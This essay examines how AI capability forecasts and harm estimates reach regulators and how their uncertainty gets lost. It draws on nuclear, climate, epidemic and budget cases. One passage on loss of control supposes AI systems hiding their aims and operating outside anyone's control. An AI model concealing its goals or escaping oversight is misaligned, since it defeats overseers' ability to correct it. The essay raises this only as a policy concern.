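# Transparency and uncertainty in the AI forecasts that regulators use

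## What regulators are told about future AI, and what they must decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, or what harm they may cause. Governments use them because AI systems change faster than laws. A rule that takes three years to write will apply to systems that did not exist when drafting began. AI companies, research institutes, forecasting groups and international expert panels all supply forecasts, and some rules, including the European Union's, now require developers to supply them.

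A capability timeline forecasts when AI systems will be able to do a specific task, such as finishing a month-long software project with little help. A harm estimate forecasts how likely or how large a specific harm will be, such as the chance that an amateur with an AI assistant produces a dangerous pathogen. Harm estimates are harder to make because they require a capability timeline and further guesses about who would misuse the capability and what other obstacles they would face.

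### Who makes the forecasts

Most capability timelines come from one of four methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for RAND, an American policy research institute. Surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities. Prediction platforms pool the guesses of many forecasters and reward accuracy. Compute-based forecast models estimate when the computing power available to train AI systems will reach some threshold, often an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. Large language models drafted most of the RAND report's text under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it.

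Forecast dates for advanced AI depend heavily on which event is being forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Part of that 69-year gap is reasonable, because automating labour requires deployment as well as capability, and part probably comes from how the questions were worded. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

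Developers publish their own forecasts, mostly in the safety documents that accompany a new AI model. They know their systems best, but they have money at stake. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, warns that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, for the second edition of their report. Much of what they tell policymakers about the future comes from other people's forecasting. They cite a trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They also cite a pilot study of the chance that the next few years will compress six years of AI progress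 into two. AI forecasting experts put that chance at 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate prediction) put it at 8%. The report also includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, all presented as plausible and without probabilities, which range from stagnation to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues cite the same METR trend, so a regulator who reads both documents still has only one measurement of it.

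### Which decisions depend on them

Regulators use these forecasts when they set thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Some laws use a size of harm as the cutoff instead. Regulators also choose when a rule takes effect, how much to spend on inspectors and test laboratories, and which safeguards a developer must have in place before releasing an AI system.

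Some of these choices depend more than others on when AI capabilities arrive. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond when a dangerous capability is first demonstrated, before release, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They argue that labour policy can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but that benefit systems and retraining programmes must already be in place by then. Technical expertise inside government is worth paying for on any timeline.

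### The evidence dilemma

AI systems gain capabilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the resulting difficulty the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on thin evidence, they may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or find that a leap in capabilities has made mitigation impossible. Bengio and colleagues describe greater risks from acting early than the first edition did, warning that early measures may also cause harm and that ineffective ones may become entrenched.

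The dilemma is harder when a capability gives little warning and the protection takes long to build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer's safety plan, states fairly confidently that AI progress does not usually involve large jumps as long as the inputs grow smoothly. It therefore says that some risks can wait, since better evidence may show that the worry was unfounded, and mitigations are easier to design once engineers know how a capability arises. For severe harms, however, it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues are less sure that progress is smooth. AI models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step, and experts disagree on how predictable such leaps are.

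The hardest risk to protect against in time is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that, if the risk is real, dealing with it will take a great deal of safety research and institution-building in advance. According to the report, waiting for a clear signal might not leave enough time, at least if progress is extremely fast and AI systems commonly hide their aims.

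Acting early also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Compliance costs favour established firms over start-ups, and nobody can count the research that a rule deterred. Sarma and colleagues, who list these harms, add that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof leads regulators to systematically neglect some risks. They note that calls for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985, and conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence.

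The California report turns that idea into policy recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Bommasani and colleagues quote the dilemma in its 2025 wording and note that some experts place the less established risks decades away, while others expect harm on a societal scale within months. They recommend policies that generate evidence whichever group is right. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and tests, outside researchers would get access to AI models, and companies would report harmful incidents after release. These measures cost less than restricting the technology, but the expense can still be large. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for the American scheme of mandatory reports on cyber incidents.

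Incident reports arrive after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count predictions as evidence as well. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. That example seems too easy, because physicists understood the bomb, whereas the report describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. Climate policy is a closer parallel. The British government's Stern Review estimated that ignoring climate change would cost 5% of GDP a year in the long run, and possibly as much as 20%, while reducing emissions would cost about 1%. Reducing emissions was cheaper anywhere in that wide range, provided that the economic model behind the figures was sound.

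The report's choice of cases is also selective. Its three main case studies are early internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels, and in all three the people who gave early warning were right. These cases show the harm that can follow when a true warning is ignored. A regulator assessing a forecast also needs to know how often warnings are false, which these cases cannot show.

### From data to decision

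A forecast passes through six steps before it informs a regulatory decision, and information about its uncertainty can be lost at any of them. METR's trend, as Bengio and colleagues present it, can serve as an example.

1. Data: researchers assembled about 170 research and software tasks, established how long skilled people need for them, and recorded which ones AI agents completed.
2. Assumptions: the trend continues at its past rate, and success on test tasks stands for success at work. The test tasks leave out much of what makes real work messy, such as incomplete information.
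3. Forecast model: the time horizon, here the length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time, doubles every seven months.
4. Reported number: from a starting point of 30 minutes, AI systems handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030.
5. Disclosure: the developer or institute hands over the number together with as much of the data, assumptions and doubts as it chooses, or as the law demands.
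6. Decision: the regulator sets a threshold or a date, or leaves things as they are.

The reported number is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over two years, 30 minutes grows to about five and a half hours if the doubling time is seven months, and to 32 hours if it is four months. A faster pace is plausible. Sarma and colleagues mention that the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 came out above the trend when METR evaluated it in December 2025, though on the version of the measure that uses a 50% success threshold.

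### How to read a forecast

Suppose that a forecasting group states, at the start of 2026, that AI systems will reach some named capability with "median 2030, 80% interval 2027 to 2045". (The forecast is invented, and each year stands for its first day.)

A median of 2030 means the group thinks the capability is as likely to arrive before 2030 as it is to arrive later or never. The 80% interval means the group sees an 80% chance that it arrives between 2027 and 2045. By the usual convention, the other 20% is split equally, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2045 or never. The group therefore gives the three years from 2027 to 2030 the same 40% chance as the fifteen years from 2030 to 2045.

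If an adviser passes on only "2030", a legislature that needs three years to pass a law, and will have it in force by 2029, would conclude that it has a year to spare. The whole forecast would let it estimate both risks in the evidence dilemma. If the first 40% is spread evenly over its three years, the chance that the capability arrives before the law does is 10% plus two thirds of 40%, or about 37%. The chance that the capability has still not arrived in 2035, when the law has been in force for six years, is 10% plus two thirds of the other 40%, which is also about 37%.

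Whether anyone should believe the group depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about eighty out of a hundred of their 80% intervals contain the true value. The intervals must also be narrow enough to be useful, since one from 2027 to 3000 would rarely miss but would be no help in making decisions. We can't judge calibration from one forecast, and no forecast of human-level AI has come due. The nearest substitute that Sarma and colleagues describe is an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the true score fell in the far upper tail of their predictions. Even a good record on short-term questions may not carry over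 to a distant event without precedent.

The spread from 2027 to 2045 comes from randomness and ignorance, which statisticians call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Randomness is chance in the world, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips or a long-shot research idea that happens to work. Ignorance is a lack of knowledge about something that has a definite answer, such as how fast AI training has been growing more efficient. A regulator can reduce ignorance by paying for tests or requiring disclosure, but it can only allow a margin for randomness.

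Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a forecast model. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, but the studies do not rule out rates from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, twofold compounds to a factor of 16, threefold to 81 and sixfold to 1,296. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁴ at the middle rate, and below 10²³ at the fastest, to keep covering models with the same capability. Yet Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the upper bound could cut the computing requirement by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. That is roughly what the twofold and threefold rates give, so their range seems to omit the sixfold rate.

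Structural uncertainty is the possibility that the forecast model has the wrong form. An interval calculated from a single model does not account for this possibility, because it assumes that the model's form is right. The OECD illustrates one of its scenarios with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. An analyst in 1960 could have fitted a growth curve to the record, allowed for uncertainty in the growth rate, and published an interval for 1990 that did not contain the actual speed.

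### False precision and vagueness

False precision means stating a result more exactly than the evidence allows. Giving "2030" on its own is an example. The 37% worked out above is another if it is read as more exact than "somewhat over one in three", because it assumes an even spread that the forecasters never claimed. An interval can also be falsely precise if it reflects uncertainty about the forecast model's parameters but not about its form. Sarma and colleagues decline to give a definitive timeline because, they write, such precision would be misleading.

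Forecasts can also have the opposite fault of being too vague to check. Scoring a forecast requires an event, a date and a probability, and developers have tended to leave out at least one of them. Bommasani and colleagues collect several examples from early 2025. OpenAI expected its AI models to become able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats "in the near future", but gave no date. Google found it "possible" that revised versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro would reach its critical level for cyberattacks within a few months, which is a rough date with hardly any indication of probability. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next AI model might require a stricter set of safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic did add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that they were needed. That outcome is consistent with a substantial probability, but the opposite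 outcome would have been too. If Anthropic had written "60%", the forecast might still have been poor, but outsiders could have recorded it and, after twenty or thirty more like it, judged how reliable Anthropic's percentages were.

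## How earlier policy models misled their users

Governments have used forecast models for decades, and in some fields reviewers have rechecked the calculations. The four cases here come from nuclear safety, climate economics, epidemic control and public budgeting. The nuclear case is the most relevant to AI because *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names it as an inspiration for AI risk modeling.

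### Nuclear power: the Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate the probability of a serious reactor accident so that it could advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what reactor owners must pay after an accident. A 1957 government study had put an upper bound on the possible damage but gave no probability, because experts did not think they could estimate one. Analysts could not calculate the probability from past accidents either, because no American commercial reactor of the usual type had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and can release large amounts of radioactivity.

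Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the work, which took three years and about four million dollars. The result was NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulation of reactors in 1975.)

Rasmussen's team broke the accident into smaller failures for which some data existed. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of a safety system and traces it back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. The analysts assigned a probability to each small failure and combined these probabilities.

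Suppose a reactor pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and the core melts if both emergency pumps then fail. Each pump fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in ten million years. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flooded room, both fail about one time in 1,000, and a melt is roughly ten times as likely. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and data on single pumps would not reveal it.

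The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the hundred reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. The team then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population data to estimate deaths. A person living near a reactor had one chance in five billion per year of dying in an accident there, compared with one in 4,000 of dying in a car accident. The chance of an accident at any of the hundred reactors killing 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American population centre. According to notes under the charts, the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

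These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident, and cancers were listed in a separate table. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the NRC estimated 170 extra cancers a year at first, with most of the cancers occurring within a few decades.

In its press release, the NRC told officials and the public that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Hendrie (1979), writing to Congress as the commission's chairman, attached a statement that quotes the release at length. None of the quoted figures has a range.

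#### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its Executive Summary. In response, the NRC appointed a committee in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and past defenders of the study. The committee reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that it could not tell whether the core melt probability was too high or too low. It was certain, however, that the study's error bound of a factor of five was too small, though it did not have time to work out a better one.

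Their most striking example concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If failures were independent, all three would fail with probability 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion). If one rod failure in a hundred disabled all the rods, the probability would be 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). The team had no good way to choose between these values, so it assumed that the true probability followed a log-normal distribution, which is symmetrical when plotted by powers of ten. This gave an estimate of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), whose exponent is midway between the other two.

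Lewis and colleagues noted that an ordinary bell curve would have put the estimate at the plain average of the two starting values, about half of 10⁻⁶. The choice of curve alone changed the answer by a factor of 500, and nothing known about control rods favoured one curve over the other. The committee also rejected both starting values, calling the lower one absurd. It advised that when data are this poor, analysts should give bounds and no point estimate (a single number without a range).

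This error's final effect was smaller than the example suggests. The committee cited a calculation based on an actual event, in which the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor in Germany failed a test. One such failure in 659 reactor-years, with monthly tests, implies that the system fails in about six of every 100,000 emergencies. That is four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

The error bounds omitted other sources of uncertainty. Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of one type of core melt by a factor of ten, but many of the 98 lacked it. The team derived some probability distributions from only a few data points. Reviewers struggled to follow any calculation through the report, which made mistakes harder to find.

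Lewis's committee accepted expert judgement in principle. It noted that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities and match the results remarkably well over many races. Engineers who knew a component well could reasonably estimate how often it failed, but estimates needed extra caution where nobody had any experience, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. The committee also judged the tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

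#### The commission's response and the defence

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. It kept the method, as Hendrie told Congress. Staff could use the probabilities to compare two designs or to decide which accidents deserved research, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone who compared nuclear risk with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty. The commission would send out further copies of the study only with the Lewis report.

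The estimate seems to have influenced what officials believed more than what they formally decided. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the NRC's staff and not the Lewis who chaired the review, circulated an internal survey of how the agency had used the study. The survey found only a few licensing matters in which the study played a substantive role, and three that needed another look. But the agency had not properly qualified the uncertainties in most of its correspondence about the study, some of which had gone to Congress.

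Defenders of the study argued that its errors made nuclear power look more dangerous than it was. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's mean risk was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the committee's main complaint. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, conceded only that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly", according to *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article that compared the study with operating experience. Harold Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he believed Rasmussen himself agreed about the uncertainty.

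Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt within the first thousand reactor-years is about 5%. If the true rate were 12 times lower, the chance would be about 0.4%. One accident isn't enough to show which rate was right, but it makes the claim that the study was far too pessimistic harder to believe.

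The study's findings about the relative importance of different risks held up better. It had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. A few months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect that finding.

### Climate economics: what a ton of carbon costs

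The second case is the social cost of carbon, the harm to society from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Economists estimate it with integrated assessment models, which convert emissions into warming, warming into lost economic output, and future losses into their value today. In 2010, a US government working group ran three of these models and arrived at a central estimate of $21 per ton, which it raised to $33 in 2013. Regulators could then count each ton avoided as a benefit when weighing a rule's costs.

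Pindyck (2013) concludes in *Climate Change Policy* that we learn "very little" from these models. He thinks that emitting carbon does serious harm and supports a tax on it, but he objects that modellers choose several inputs almost freely and that those inputs determine the result. William Nordhaus, who built one of the first such models, put the harm at about $20 per ton or less. Nicholas Stern, whose review for the British government came up in the previous section, put it at more than $200. Pindyck argues that either man would have come close to the other's answer with the other's assumptions.

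#### The discount rate

The most important of these assumptions is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future loss shrinks when an economist converts it into today's money. A standard formula gives it as

R = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is how much less we value people's welfare for each year it lies in the future, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, so a high η means a loss matters less if our descendants are wealthy.

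Nordhaus chose values that fit market data, with δ at 1.5% and η at 2. If consumption grows by 2% a year, his rate is 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%. Stern argued that valuing later generations less is unethical, so he set δ near zero, with η at 1. At the same growth rate, his rate is about 2%. The American working group used a central value of 3% without claiming that it was correct.

If a climate disaster would cost one trillion dollars N years from now, its cost in today's terms is one trillion dollars divided by (1 + R)^N, where R is the annual discount rate.

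| Discount rate | Value today if the harm comes in 10 years | Value today if it comes in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | $585 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 3% (US working group) | $744 billion | $52 billion |
| 2% (Stern) | $820 billion | $138 billion |

Under Stern's discount rate, the present value of a harm ten years away is 40% higher than under Nordhaus's, and the value of the same harm a hundred years away is 29 times as high. Even if two governments agreed completely about the climate and the damage, one using Nordhaus's rate would refuse to spend $10 billion now to prevent the harm a hundred years away, while one using Stern's would spend $100 billion.

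More data would not necessarily resolve disagreement over the discount rate. Part of the rate describes how people save and invest, which economists can measure, but another part expresses how much we owe to people who are not yet born. Pindyck calls the time preference δ a policy parameter, meaning that policymakers have to choose it. Someone who sees only the $21 estimate does not learn that the working group has already made that choice.

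#### The damage function

The damage function in a climate-economy model converts degrees of warming into lost output. Nordhaus used a formula in which the loss grows roughly with the square of the temperature rise. Pindyck writes that the damage functions in most of these models are "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation".

Modellers typically choose the numbers so that two degrees of warming costs about 1 or 2% of output and three or four degrees costs about 2 to 4%. Nordhaus supported his choice with a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel. But the panel had taken that range from a survey of similar models, so the support was partly circular.

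Two damage curves can predict similar losses from mild warming and very different losses from severe warming. Suppose that two degrees of warming reduces output by 1%. Six degrees then reduces it by 9% if damage grows with the square of the warming, and by 27% if it grows with the cube. At three degrees the losses are about 2% and 3%, so a record of mild warming would barely distinguish the two curves. This uncertainty about the shape of the curve is called structural uncertainty, and it is greatest for the catastrophes that Pindyck thinks matter most to climate policy.

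The amount of warming is uncertain too, although here the modellers can draw on physics. Pindyck uses a simple equation in which climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is proportional to 1/(1 − f), where f measures how strongly warming feeds on itself. Raising f from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the warming, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it again, so a modest error in f causes a large error in the predicted warming. The working group ran its models with a distribution of values for climate sensitivity, but Pindyck suspects that the distribution was too narrow because it was based on the assumption that f follows a bell curve.

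Running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs in this way is called a Monte Carlo simulation. In a later passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), Pindyck argues that this method cannot solve the problem when nobody knows the correct equations. He prefers a simple sensitivity analysis, which changes the key inputs and shows how far the result moves. Readers of the table above can see immediately that the result depends heavily on the discount rate, which they might not notice if thousands of simulations had blended the three rates into one smooth distribution.

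#### The modellers' reply

The modellers had already admitted some of this. Nordhaus called the damage function a major source of uncertainty in his model, and Richard Tol, who built another of the three, described some of his equations as ad hoc. Stern published a long defence of his assumptions. The economists Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant later argued, against Pindyck, that the models were useful.

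The practical case for the models is that regulators have to decide despite the uncertainty. An agency setting a fuel standard compares the standard's costs with its benefits. If it leaves out the damage from carbon emissions because the amount is uncertain, it in effect counts that damage as zero. Almost everyone in the debate, including Pindyck, thinks zero is wrong. Users of a model also have to write down their assumptions, which is how Pindyck could find the ones he objects to.

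Pindyck would replace the models with rough estimates, acceptable to a range of economists and climate scientists, of how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would destroy. He compares this to the way analysts thought about nuclear war. If preventing the catastrophe is worth the cost under all reasonable assumptions, the case for strict policy is strong. Using such estimates would be more honest about the evidence, but it would still require a discount rate and rest on judgements that nobody can check. Pindyck accepts $21 or $33 as a starting point for a tax that governments could adjust later. In practice, he therefore disagrees with the modellers less than his language suggests, and mostly about how much confidence to place in the number.

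### Epidemics: Report 9 and CovidSim

On 16 March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London published Report 9, on how far social restrictions could reduce deaths from COVID-19. They predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 if the government slowed the epidemic without trying to stop it. The report helped move British policy towards suppression, which means keeping infections low until a vaccine or treatment arrives.

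The predictions came from CovidSim, a program the group had adapted from an earlier model of pandemic influenza. It simulates individual people placed on a map according to population density. They meet others at home, school, university and work, and in the wider community, and sometimes infect them. The user chooses which restrictions apply and when. In one suppression scenario, social distancing and school closures begin when new intensive care cases exceed 60 a week and stop when they fall below 15. The report predicted 8,700 deaths for that scenario if each infected person at first infects 2.4 others. It showed results for several infection rates and triggers, but gave a single figure for each combination.

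A team of British, Dutch and Polish computational scientists tested the program and published the results in 2021. They could reproduce the figures in Report 9 exactly, but only in one cloud computing environment, not on an ordinary Linux machine. They then examined how much uncertainty in the inputs would affect the predictions.

CovidSim has 940 input parameters, too many to vary at once. With help from the Imperial group, the team chose 60 that might matter, then used trial runs to narrow these to 19. The team gave each of the 19 a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely. It then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, concentrating the sampling on the parameters that affected deaths most.

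In the scenario described above, the average prediction was almost double the published figure of 8,700. That figure was near the bottom of the interval that contained 68% of the probability, and the upper tail reached five or six times as high. Anyone who saw only the published figure would have taken it for the middle of the plausible range.

The team also measured how much the program amplified uncertainty. It divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean, so that it could compare inputs and outputs measured in different units. The relative spread in predicted deaths was about three times the average relative spread in the inputs for the stricter scenario, and about twice for the looser one. If the inputs typically varied by 20% around their means, for example, predicted deaths would vary by about 60% and 40%. (The published summary describes the larger result as 300%, meaning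 that the uncertainty tripled.)

Three of the 19 inputs accounted for about half of the variation in one scenario and two thirds in the other. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which mattered mainly at the start. The other two, which depend on human behaviour as well as biology, were the effect of social distancing on contacts and the delay before people with symptoms isolated themselves.

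Even the wider ranges did not contain the UK's recorded deaths, which rose well above the distribution for the stricter scenario. The distribution for the looser scenario fitted better, but still poorly. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, probably because the real one had started earlier than the Imperial group assumed. The ranges came from varying 19 parameters, but the infection rate and triggers were fixed within each scenario, and the equations were the same in every run.

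Report 9 did not claim that its settings would match the death toll of the following months, as the 2021 team itself pointed out. It argued that the government needed several restrictions at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. That conclusion holds even with a large error in the forecast. Six times 8,700 is about 52,000, roughly a tenth of the 510,000 deaths predicted if nobody acted. The exact figure matters more for narrower decisions, such as when to reopen schools or how many hospital beds to prepare.

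The estimate of 510,000 deaths is harder to assess. It assumed that neither the government nor individuals would change their behaviour, which the paper called unlikely. People did change their behaviour, partly because of forecasts like this one, so the estimate can't be checked against what happened.

### Budget scoring: one number for each bill

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how much a bill before the US Congress would raise or lower the federal deficit, usually over ten years. In March 2010 it estimated that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion between 2010 and 2019, but it gave no range around that figure.

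The economist Charles Manski uses this score as an example of what he calls "incredible certitude". The legislation changed how insurers, employers, hospitals and patients would behave, and nobody had tried such a programme nationally. Manski argues that $138 billion could only have been a very rough estimate, yet newspapers and politicians repeated it as though the CBO had measured it. He thinks the CBO should publish a range.

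The score was fragile because it was a small difference between much larger amounts, which the score alone did not show. The CBO put the gross cost of expanding insurance coverage at about $940 billion and expected new taxes and spending cuts to more than cover it. If coverage had cost 15% more and everything else had gone as predicted, the whole saving would have disappeared. This was the most useful fact about the estimate for a legislator who wanted to know whether the bill would raise or lower the deficit.

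The case for a single number is that Congress needs a figure to check whether a bill stays within the limits set by budget rules. The CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes and treats every bill the same way, whichever party wrote it. If it published only a range, supporters and opponents of a bill would each quote the end that suited them. The range would also need its own assumptions, which might be no better founded than those behind the single estimate.

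These are good reasons to have one official number, but weaker reasons to publish only that number. Congress could apply its rules to the central estimate and still see the range next to it. The CBO already publishes ranges around its projections for the whole economy. It can base those ranges on a long record of past errors, which it lacks for many bills because they are the first of their kind.

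### Which faults recur

In all four fields, any uncertainty that analysts published was smaller than the real uncertainty, usually because they varied some of the inputs but not the form of the model. Rasmussen's team gave the control rods a failure rate but never tested its choice of curve, and later runs of CovidSim varied the parameters but not the equations. To judge the real uncertainty, readers would have needed to see the results of a different, equally defensible model.

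The forecasts also depended mostly on a few assumptions. This made them fragile, but it should also have made them easier to explain. An official can't check 940 parameters, but could have asked the Imperial group what it assumed about social distancing, or the climate modellers what discount rate they used.

Model results also lost their uncertainty estimates after the modellers had finished. WASH-1400 stated an uncertainty of a factor of five, which was inadequate, but the NRC left even that out of the figures it quoted to the public. Lewis and colleagues observed that the Executive Summary was by far the most widely read part of the study. Better error bounds in the main volumes would have done little for people who read only the summary.

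In two of the cases, comparisons held up better under review than absolute numbers. The NRC kept using the method it had inherited, probabilistic risk assessment, to compare reactor designs, and the method now plays a major role in its regulation. Report 9 was more reliable on whether to act than on how many people would die. In climate economics, however, Nordhaus and Stern made different assumptions that changed the ranking of the policies as well as the numbers. Nordhaus wanted modest cuts in emissions at first, while Stern wanted drastic ones.

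Other difficulties are mostly specific to one field. The discount rate dominates climate economics because the harms are so distant, but it would hardly matter for a pandemic. Epidemic forecasts can change the behaviour they predict. In budgeting, congressional procedures create the demand for a single number. The nuclear analysts had to deal with common causes that disable several safety systems at once, but they had the advantage of working with parts such as pumps and valves, which have known functions and, in many cases, records of failure. Jackson and colleagues warn that the method assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor.

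## Criteria for a model that is fit to inform policy

Weather forecasters have tested millions of forecasts against what happened, so an airline can rely on their models without studying them. Nobody can yet test forecasts of advanced AI this way, so regulators have to judge a forecast by how the modellers produced it. The law gives them little help. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

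Economists, statisticians and government analysts have worked on the same problem in other fields. Their advice can be condensed into seven questions for a regulator to put to a modeller:

1. What exactly are you forecasting, and how would we know that it had happened?
2. What have you assumed, and why?
3. How far does the answer move if you change those assumptions?
4. What have you left out?
5. Whose values have you built in?
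6. Can someone else rerun the calculation?
7. How does the answer bear on the choice we have to make?

### Defining the target

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, has a strict test for the first question. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) call a question well defined if assessors could, at least in principle, specify a study or procedure that would settle the answer. They tell EFSA's assessors to check a draft question word by word and replace ambiguous words, such as "high", and words that imply a policy judgement, such as "safe" or "negligible".

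A forecast should be worded so that people who otherwise disagree could agree on whether it came true. "AI systems will pose a high cyber risk by 2028" fails this test. A version that passes might be "before 2028, an AI system working without human help will take control of a specified test network in at least ten of twenty attempts".

The regulator cares about hospitals and power stations, but the new version is about a test network. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, calls this sacrificing relevance for certitude. Researchers who cannot credibly estimate the quantity that matters give a precise estimate of a different one, and readers confuse the two. A modeller can reduce the confusion by stating the measurable target and, as a separate assumption, how success on it relates to harm outside the laboratory.

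A forecast can also be clear and relevant to the subject but useless for the decision. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability under different policies. If the chance of a serious theft of an AI model were 20% under present rules and 12% under a proposed security rule, the official could weigh the reduction of eight percentage points against the rule's cost.

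### What assumptions buy

With the data fixed, an analyst can only reach a sharper conclusion by making stronger assumptions. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

Take METR's trend in time horizons, again starting from 30-minute tasks and looking two years ahead.

| Assumption about the next two years | Forecast time horizon |
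|---|---|
| Progress is anywhere between a standstill and a doubling every four months | 30 minutes to 32 hours |
| The time horizon keeps doubling, every four to seven months | 5.4 to 32 hours |
| The time horizon doubles every seven months | 5.4 hours |

The forecast becomes more precise from row to row because the assumptions get stronger, without any new evidence about AI. Manski recommends that researchers first report what follows from assumptions weak enough to be widely credible, and then show what stronger assumptions would add. Readers can then use the forecast from the last row whose assumptions they accept.

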